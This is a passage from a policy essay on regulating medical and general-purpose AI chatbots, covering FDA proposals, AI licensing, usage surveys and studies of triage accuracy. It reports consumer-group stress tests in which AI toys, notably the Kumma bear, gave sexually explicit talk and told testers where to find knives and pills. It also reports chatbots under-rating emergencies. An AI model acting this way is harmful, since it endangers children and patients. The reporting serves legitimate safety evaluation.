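The agency would judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general facts can end in advice about what to do that night. It may treat advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to clinicians, because patients cannot check it. It would also count sending everyone to hospital as a failure.

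#### An exam for the device

The company would then put the product through benchmarks, standard tests that it can run in large numbers without patients. The FDA lists ten elements to test, including recognising an emergency, staying within the product's scope under pressure, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses by weight and kidney function, and performing equally well across demographic groups, accents and levels of literacy. A company would not necessarily test all ten, because the selection depends on the product's intended use and risk. Another language model could mark the answers if it was independent of both the company and the developer of the model being tested.

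Benchmarks may not predict how a product performs in a clinic, so a second stage would check it in realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the options, which range from running the product on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. In between, a company could run the product silently alongside normal care, hire actors to play patients, or ask clinicians to judge real cases. The FDA doesn't suggest that every product needs a prospective study.

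#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. The company might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms get such devices cleared, has urged this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good when a product's model changes often. But monitoring finds a dangerous error only after patients have been exposed to it, and only if somebody records it.

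American experience on that point is discouraging. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a series of FDA monitoring schemes with incomplete data and poor compliance. The FDA itself warns against using its main database of device incidents to estimate how often incidents happen. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that an earlier guidance document allowed for a similar trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

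#### Master files for models

Under one proposal, a model developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" about its model, and device makers could cite the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

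The master file could hold much of what the AI Act's minimum list for builders omits, including known failures in health care, test results by subgroup and a commitment to announce updates. But unlike the Act's list, the file would be voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A hospital supplier with a small order has little power to demand a file from a company with hundreds of millions of users.

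### What the comments asked for

The paper received more than 500 comments from patients, health care organisations and device firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing devices for general "competency", which it fears would imply human-like ability. It wants companies to test devices on the tasks they are meant to perform, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when she needs urgent help, under the conditions of intended use. These examples are close to some of the FDA's ten elements, so part of the dispute is over the word "competency". The main disagreement is over whether good results on those tasks should count as evidence for uses the maker has not declared.

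The Chamber also asks the FDA not to turn the risk axes into a new classification system. It warns that if the boundaries were sharp, firms would be tempted to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default, because a tool that suggests topics for the next appointment differs from one that tells the patient to change her medicine today. The Chamber and the FDA may nearly agree on this last point, since the axes already distinguish those two tools.

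Others have disputed whether generative AI needs new rules. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a separate consultation on AI devices after sale, patients asked for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. If the companies won lighter testing before sale and also defeated mandatory monitoring, patients would lose both the fuller testing and the monitoring meant to make up for it.

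A general test can also leave out people its designers forgot. Ruttenberg (2026) complains in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users, such as autistic people, who may describe symptoms or interpret instructions differently from other users.

### Should AI hold a medical licence?

Some doctors want AI to be licensed as clinicians are. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal by its fellow Eric Bressman and colleagues to license clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. They argue that the FDA's framework suits a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. A generative product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-in, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Ezekiel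 Emanuel and Robert Wachter consider a licence especially important for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision.

Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would license AI according to whether it informs or acts autonomously, with risk tiers based on the patient's condition. It would create a board that needs a two-thirds majority to adopt any rule restricting what the AI may do or limiting entry to the market. That would make it harder to tighten the rules after an accident, which is odd for a safety law. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that companies are lobbying for a single federal licence to avoid having to satisfy each state separately. Utah has gone ahead with an experiment in AI prescribing. A bill in Congress to let AI systems prescribe with state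 approval had not left committee when Penn LDI described it.

Licensing AI would resemble this approach, because a licensed doctor may treat almost any condition. But a licence would cover only AI that works as a clinician. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, excludes systems that advise a clinician who makes the final decision. A company that presents its assistant as a writing tool would not apply for a licence, so the use it declared would still determine whether the rules applied. Discipline would also work differently, because a suspended doctor's patients can see a colleague, while suspending a widely used model could interrupt care for millions of people on the same day.

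### Is AI a medical device at all?

Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, argues that American regulators were wrong to extend the rules for medical devices to software and then to AI. Congress wrote the modern rules in 1976 for physical objects. The FDA extended them to software in the late 1980s because software worked together with hardware, and later to AI because AI worked together with software. Kim thinks both steps mistook things that work together for things of the same kind. Programmers build ordinary software function by function and can inspect its code, whereas a trained model consists of statistical relationships. Its structure reveals almost nothing about what it does, so the only way to find out is to test it.

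As a result, 96 per cent of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market as substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Kim traces one AI product for assessing breast density back through a chain of predecessors, most of which contained no AI. In a 2024 study that Kim cites, only 3 per cent of approved AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial.

Kim explains why this matters for off-label use. A doctor can judge whether a catheter suits a vein outside its declared use by comparing their sizes. She cannot work out a drug's effects from its structure, but trials have established a safe range of doses. With an AI device, she may have neither a simple comparison nor a tested safe range. Kim's example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts doctors to scans with possible signs of stroke so they can read those first. To do this, the model must in effect detect strokes. If its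 alerts often prove right, doctors may start to treat them as diagnoses, and this use could become standard care before anyone has studied it.

The argument is weak as an interpretation of the statute, though much stronger as a criticism of the testing. The software exclusions of 2016 would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority over planned updates to devices, and the agency now applies that authority to AI.

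Kim proposes that a new AI device should have to match its predecessor's performance on fresh data, and that the FDA should be able to refuse clearance because of what a device could do beyond its declared use. Kim also suggests that Congress or the FDA could move AI to the agency's drug centre or, better in the long run, create a new centre for it. These proposals are mainly meant for narrow tools such as image readers. If the FDA had the same power over products built on general-purpose models, it could refuse nearly every application for clearance, because such models can always do more than their declared use.

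Kim also disagrees with the FDA about whether to examine the model or the finished product, comparing the software around a model to the capsule around a medicine. The comparison is misleading for a chatbot, because instructions and filters change what the user reads. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, for example, a filter replaced some of Llama-3's answers. The FDA therefore has good reason to test the finished product, though it could also ask for evidence about the model.

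### Does general competence show that a use is safe?

The main objection to this view is that a good average score is weak evidence that a model will do well in a particular use. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern children. A model that fails all 20 and passes the rest scores 98 per cent. Single-task systems also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In a 2022 review that Kim cites, 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology did worse on data from sources not used to develop them, a few by more than 20 per cent.

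Even doctors need more than proof of general competence. A medical licence may allow a dermatologist to treat a premature baby, but each hospital decides separately which procedures a doctor may perform there. In the FDA's discussion paper, the intended use likewise determines the tests, and the product is then checked in realistic conditions.

Supporters can reply that some behaviours matter in almost every use. A model should recognise an emergency, say when it can't answer reliably, and give the same answer when a question is reworded. A developer can test for these behaviours without knowing who will use the model, though no advance testing will cover every situation. It can also break down its results by age and language, so that a builder or a hospital can see where the 20 failures occurred as well as the 98 per cent success rate.

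The view is therefore defensible only in a limited form. Duties for the model can set a minimum standard of conduct and make the developer share what it knows, but somebody still has to test the dosing tool on children's doses. If regulators accepted the model's general results in place of that test, patients would be less safe than under a narrow declaration like UpDoc's.

### What the view implies for the three cases

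In case A, the developer should know how often its model gets a child's dose wrong, because doctors will predictably ask it to calculate doses by weight, even if the terms of use exclude this. It should publish that error rate or train the model to say that the doctor must check the dose. Neither legal system requires this today. The AI Act's duties for models do not mention dosing. The FDA's benchmarks do, but the agency has not adopted them, and they would apply only to medical devices. The paediatrician remains responsible for the dose she gives, but she could take a published error rate into account.

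In case B, the view would give the model's developer duties in addition to the toy firm's own. The AI Act already entitles the firm to information about the model it builds the toy on. The most useful additions would be test results for conversations with children and notice of updates. The FDA is considering similar contents for master files. The firm would still have to test the toy with six-year-olds, because the developer does not know what voice, name or bedtime stories the firm will give it.

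The boy in case C would benefit most from this view. A duty to recognise suicidal users and direct them to help would protect him whether or not he lied about his age, and would not depend on a clinician, a product builder or a medical claim. European law requires much less. If the model carries systemic risk and the assistant contributes to his death, the model's developer may have to report a serious incident. The developer probably would not have to report anything if he only became lonelier and more depressed over a year of nightly conversations.

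## Whether people keep to declared uses, and whether labels make them

The dispute between these views matters more or less in practice depending on whether people use chatbots as their makers intended. If nearly everyone did, the maker's declaration would settle most cases, and the 15-year-old in case C would be a rare exception. If many people ignore the declaration despite warnings, a regulator can learn little from it about how people use the product.

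No published study seems to measure what share of chatbot use falls outside declared uses. The share would be hard to define because makers offer a chatbot for some purposes, exclude a few others and never mention most of what people do with it. Declared uses also change. OpenAI began offering help with medical records in January 2026, so a question about cholesterol trends that might have counted as undeclared use a year earlier is now one of the company's examples.

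### Health questions to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports the largest counts, based on the company's analysis of anonymised messages. More than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health care in a given week, and more than 40 million do so every day.

Much of this falls within declared uses. The total includes questions about hospital bills as well as requests for drug doses, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for doses or diagnoses. It counts 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. That is a tiny part of the billions of health messages it reports each week, even if the insurance count covers only the United States. Regulators would most like to know what the other messages are about.

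OpenAI also found that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. It takes this as a sign that people need information when clinics are closed. But 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside those times, so the share would be 63 per cent if people asked questions evenly around the clock, and higher if OpenAI counts weekends as closed. Either way, most of these conversations happen when people can't check the answer with an ordinary clinic.

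One of OpenAI's success stories is close to a use the company disclaims. A woman in San Francisco described her mother's symptoms to ChatGPT after her mother, who was in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. In the same month, OpenAI announced that its new health product was not intended for diagnosis. The story could support the view that how a company promotes a product should override its declared use.

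OpenAI adds that three in five American adults in its own survey had used AI tools for their health in the past three months, but it gives no sample size. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey behind the report as one of ChatGPT users, who are not typical of all adults. The figure also looks too high beside a Pew Research Center survey in which only 49 per cent of American respondents used chatbots for any purpose, as O'Sullivan reports in *AI as a secret confidant* (2026). "AI tools" may include more than chatbots, but three in five is still a doubtful estimate for the whole country.

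Company data can show that many people ask for medical advice, but even a perfect count of messages would not show how many act on the answers. Someone who asks how much insulin to take may inject the dose given in the answer, call a pharmacist or use the answer in a crime novel.

### Doctors and nurses

There is less evidence on case A, in which a clinician uses a general assistant for a task its terms exclude. OpenAI cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66 per cent of physicians said they used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2023. In 2024, 21 per cent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis, barely more than the year before. In another survey OpenAI cites, 46 per cent of nurses and 41 per cent of pharmacists used generative AI at work at least once a week.

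These figures don't separate a tool the hospital has bought and checked from a chatbot open in another browser tab. Charlotte Blease and colleagues came closer to making that distinction in early 2024, when they surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners through an online network for doctors. A fifth used generative AI in clinical practice, most often ChatGPT. Of those who explained what they used it for, 28 per cent had it suggest possible diagnoses. The survey is nearly three years old, but it suggests case A was already fairly common before hospitals had settled their policies.

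### Advice and companionship

Emotional support is harder to classify, because makers of general assistants rarely forbid adults from talking about their feelings. In the Pew survey that O'Sullivan describes, 10 per cent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 per cent used them for company. Among adults under 30, 20 per cent used them for support or advice.

Gallup found much more companion use among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey that Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covering more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Age and nationality probably explain part of the gap between Gallup's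 33 per cent and Pew's 4 per cent. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since a person can call a chatbot a companion without using it mainly for company.

"Advice" could also mean anything from help choosing shoes to help with suicidal thoughts. The published totals combine minors and adults, so they don't show how many respondents were too young for an adults-only product. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI or AI affects their social lives. Still, judging by the survey, the boy in case C seems fairly ordinary, at least in wanting a chatbot to talk to.

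### Children below the age limit

The clearest evidence that people ignore a declared limit concerns children, because researchers can check compliance with an age limit through a survey. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. Some may not have broken a rule, because they used a product for younger children or sat beside a parent.

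The institute concludes that age gating "doesn't appear to be working among the general population". The breakdown by age supports this conclusion:

| Age | Share who had used an AI chatbot or companion |
|---|---|
| 9 | 36% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 13 | 73% |

The share of children using AI rises by about as much between ages 11 and 13 as between 9 and 11. If the age limit kept many children out, one would expect a jump at 13, when they are allowed to join. This is only a rough test, because a survey of this size includes perhaps 130 children of each age. Among those who had used AI the day before, tweens and teenagers each spent about an hour on it, so the younger children were not just trying it briefly.

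In the survey, 65 per cent of the young people had used AI in their free time. That total seems reliable, because EconoTimes' *67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from a Common Sense Media survey in March. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that children turn to chatbots for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

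Parents report much less use. *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which one in ten parents said their 5- to 12-year-olds used AI chatbots. Those children were younger on average and the survey was earlier, which could explain much of the gap. But some parents probably don't know that their children use chatbots, which is a problem for supporters of the declaration view who expect parents to enforce the age limit.

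### The FoloToy bear

A child can also use a general model without opening an account, as in case B. The best-documented example is Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and buyers could choose other models through a website.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They could not test one properly because it kept losing its internet connection. They asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult topics, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

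| Toy | Ages the maker gave | Dangerous objects it helped testers find | Adult topics in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Explicit sexual detail, including ideas the testers had not raised |
| Curio's Grok, a plush rocket | 3–12 | Plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | 5–10 | Plastic bags, matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation |

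Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but it was then running a model from the French company Mistral. The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o, and some press reports confuse the two models. In those conversations the testers raised the subject and sometimes pressed it, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask in the same way. The test therefore shows what the bear could say to a child but doesn't measure how often any child heard it.

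Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket probably relied on an OpenAI model too. Yet the rocket refused to answer most of the same questions. This suggests that the toy firm's own safeguards explain much of the difference, which supports the view that whoever changes the use should answer for it. Three toys are a small sample, though, and neither Curio nor Miko makes clear which models its toy uses.

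OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use any of its models, but its usage policies let other companies build products for minors, provided that they keep those minors safe. A toy company could therefore use OpenAI's models in a bear for seven-year-olds, who were too young to open accounts themselves.

One day after PIRG published its findings about FoloToy's AI teddy bear, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that OpenAI said its rules bind every developer and that it will "monitor and enforce them". OpenAI announced action only after an outside group had bought the bear and talked to it.

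FoloToy stopped selling all its toys for a safety review and resumed after about a week. Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company's website by then offered customers OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. AFP reported that the bear, Kumma, ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. Kumma may have changed models more than once in a few days. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered Landymore's questions. In December 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

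PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous items. The panda listed ten places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys, and California plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). Child advocacy groups have asked major retailers to stop selling AI toys altogether (Carley, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, 2026).

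### The disappearing medical disclaimer

A warning is most likely to change behaviour when it appears in the answer itself, while the user is deciding what to do. Such warnings have become rare in medical answers. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put medical questions to models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 to 0.97 per cent for 2025. Disclaimers on answers about medical images also declined.

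The exact rate of decline is less certain than the direction. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year (R² = 0.944, p = 0.028). Those statistics imply that the line was fitted to only four yearly averages, and the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But OpenAI's later models fit the same pattern, with GPT-4 including a disclaimer in 16.5 per cent of its answers and GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7 per cent.

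Disclaimers were also scarce where a mistake could do harm quickly, appearing in 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions. By contrast, GPT-4 included one in 43.7 per cent of its answers on mental health.

These results weaken the argument that a company's exclusion of medical advice should settle the matter. If a company excludes diagnosis in its terms but its assistant answers medical questions without repeating the exclusion, many users will never see it. A company could reply that users soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer, and that a clear instruction to call an ambulance helps more than a standard sentence about consulting a professional. The study doesn't provide evidence on either claim, because it examined the models' answers and not the people reading them. The growth in health questions also doesn't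 show that the old warnings had held people back, since the models improved over the same years.

### Whether people read the terms

People don't read terms of service closely. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by having 543 university students sign up for a fictitious social network. Reading the terms properly would have taken at least 15 minutes, but the students spent 51 seconds on average. Almost all of them missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

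The experiment predates today's chatbots, and students who suspect that a website is harmless may read less carefully than patients would. Still, a usage policy that excludes medical advice reaches people in the same way. There seems to be much less evidence on warnings inside a chatbot's answers, such as whether people notice them and then call a doctor.

Product labels can also fail because the seller does not mean them. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colourful AI toys that were labelled for ages 13 and over but whose advertisements showed children aged 3 to 8. Even a parent who reads such a label carefully gets a misleading picture of whom the toy is for. The FDA and the European Commission's draft guidelines both propose comparing what a maker says with how it markets the product, which could allow regulators to disregard the label.

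### Controls that block a use

A label states what a product is for and leaves people to decide how to use it, while a control is meant to block certain uses. To judge a label, researchers need to know whether people noticed it and behaved differently. For a control, they need to know how many people it stopped, how many got round it and how many it stopped by mistake.

Many age limits work more like labels than controls, because a website that asks only for a date of birth just keeps out children who answer truthfully. Companies can use stronger checks, such as identity documents or software that estimates age from a person's face or messages, but these may lock out adults and collect sensitive data. The Common Sense survey measured how many children have used chatbots, but not what kind of age check they encountered, so it doesn't show how well the stronger checks work.

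Kumma offers some evidence that controls on a model's output can work. The bear was still a children's toy after the review, but FoloToy had changed its models and safeguards, and PIRG's testers no longer got the same answers. The evidence covers one product and a few conversations, with no comparison group, so it can't show which change made the difference or how long the improvement will last. Murray and colleagues also quote OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and Daily Voice reports the same pattern in the two toys that failed in 2026. Short tests may therefore overstate how well a toy's safeguards protect a child who talks to it for hours.

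An AI company can also act earlier by vetting the developers who build on its model. Futurism reports that when PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its model and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each.

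The three platforms were Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Asking about minors did not stop PIRG from building the bear, though it does give a company a record of what the developer declared, which may help the company close the account later.

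## How AI products perform on people they were not tested on

Surveys suggest that people often use AI products outside their declared uses. The harm this does depends partly on whether a product still works for people its maker never tested it on. Users may not notice when it doesn't, because the product does the same task and its answers look the same as they do for the people it was tested on.

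### Why a new population can break a working system

One reason is that diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a program checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who have cancer and clears 90 of every 100 who don't. The maker tests it in a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have cancer. Someone then offers it to the public, among whom 1 per cent do.

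| Per 1,000 people | Clinic (10% have cancer) | Public (1% have cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | about 8% |
| Missed cancers | 10 | 1 |

The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of people who have the disease, is:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

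The program is as accurate as before, but an alarm is now much less likely to be right. An all-clear is slightly more reliable, since it is wrong for about 1 in 900 people instead of 1 in 80. The opposite happens when a product moves from the public to a clinic full of sick people, where an all-clear becomes less reliable.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both can fall when patients' bodies differ from those the product was tested on. For example, a baby's heart fills more of the chest on an X-ray than an adult's, and a resting pulse of 130 is normal in a newborn but worrying in an adult. Sensitivity and specificity can also fall when people describe the same symptom in another language, or in words that the developer's test cases didn't include.

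People also rely on answers to different degrees. A radiologist who gets a false alarm looks at the scan again, whereas a parent at home may drive to hospital in the middle of the night, or may go to bed without seeking care after a false all-clear.

### What device labels say about children

Authorised medical devices should offer the best evidence on this problem, since their makers must state an intended use. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 and found indications for use for 948 of them.

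| What the indications say about age | Devices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 565 |
| A broad phrase, such as "adult patients" or "all ages" | 224 |
| A lower limit only, such as "18 years and older" | 134 |
| A lower and an upper limit | 22 |
| A narrow term, such as "newborns" | 3 |

Only 42 devices, or 4.4 per cent, had labels that specifically covered ages between 0 and 17, and five of those were solely for children. Ten of the 18 clinical areas, including dentistry and ophthalmology, had no device with such a label. Zapotoczny and colleagues point out that the American rules on device labeling, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about children or age. Vague age labels are not limited to AI devices. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* found that 26 of 101 devices covered in reports to Congress had no specific age range.

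A label that doesn't mention age makes it hard to say what counts as off-label use. A hospital could argue that software "for detecting fractures" covers a four-year-old's arm, because the label doesn't exclude children. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* takes the stricter reading and counts devices whose labels don't mention age as authorised for adults only. Most of these labels leave age out, which makes it hard to use the maker's declaration to settle who is responsible.

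It is also hard to find out how many devices have been tested on children. Six of the 42 devices labeled for specific childhood ages listed a registered clinical trial, and none of the 102 devices with generic all-ages labels did. Their makers may still have tested them on children, because a company can test image software on stored scans without registering a trial. But a doctor often cannot tell from the public record whether a company tested an "all ages" device on children or only marketed it for them.

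In an independent test in 2022, Hyun Joo Shin and colleagues ran chest X-ray software approved for adults on more than 2,000 X-rays of children in South Korea. It caught only about two-thirds of the abnormal ones. Its results improved greatly when the researchers excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or younger. The software therefore had some use for children, and a label could have allowed it for a ten-year-old but warned against it for a baby.

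### Members of the public using a chatbot

Developers have often tested general models on medical licensing exam questions. Doctors write these questions in medical language and include all the facts needed for the answer. A member of the public asking a medical question has to work out which facts to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, one used Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

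When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was better at naming conditions.

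In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also often failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. Small differences in wording could change the advice too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

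Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20 per cent of their users got the matching scenario right. Patients simulated by another language model did better than real people, and their results were poor predictors of which scenarios real people would get wrong. The FDA should consider these findings, because its discussion paper relies on benchmarks for the first stage of testing.

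The study has two important limits. The participants were paid to imagine an illness, so nobody was in pain or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher scores would help real users.

A chatbot that asks good questions could fix part of the problem. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial of such a system at one hospital, where physicians watched every conversation. The study's safety rules never required them to stop one, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. This is encouraging, but having no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3 per cent. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. People using a chatbot at home don't have a physician watching.

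### Can a chatbot tell who needs urgent care?

Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version.

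When patients plainly needed an emergency department, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52 per cent). That figure attracted a lot of attention, but it comes from only four cases about two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error. It seems to have been more likely to miss emergencies that were still developing than dramatic ones.

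OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use, according to Advisory Board (2026), because the company designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, give this reply some support. They put the same four emergency cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied only the format:

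- With the original exam-style prompt, the models under-rated 17 per cent of emergencies.
- With a message in a patient's own style and a free-text answer, they under-rated 50 per cent.
- With the same message and a one-letter answer, they under-rated 21 per cent.

Every answer behind the 50 per cent figure advised the patient to get care the same day, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The scoring system had no level for same-day care and counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also advised the patient to check something first and go to hospital if the result was bad, which a single-message test cannot score properly. Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but a regulator who saw only one of these three numbers could be badly misled.

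Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. A consumer product may have different instructions, tools and safeguards from the model that developers access directly. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) therefore sets out to compare answers to the same 50 patient questions through consumer and developer access.

Newer models appear to do better on breathing problems, where ChatGPT Health did worst. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-rated 8, and Grok 4.1 under-rated 11. The cases differ from those in the earlier test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

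*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases that people had posted online, running each case ten times per model. It found no general improvement across the models. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 217 of 450 answers wrong, and all but one of those errors recommended more urgent care than necessary. Such caution is safer for the person asking, but it sends many healthy people to a doctor. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about how often the models miss them.

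### Distress, old age and other languages

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. Overall, the banner appeared in four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

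The models behind the chatbots do better when they have all the facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5 per cent (uncertainty range about 2 to 16 per cent). In all 23 cases the chatbot still recommended care within 48 hours rather than emergency care, often because the person had not mentioned active suicidal intent. In nearly all their other mistakes, the chatbots were too cautious. Newer models were not consistently better at spotting emergencies than older ones from the same family.

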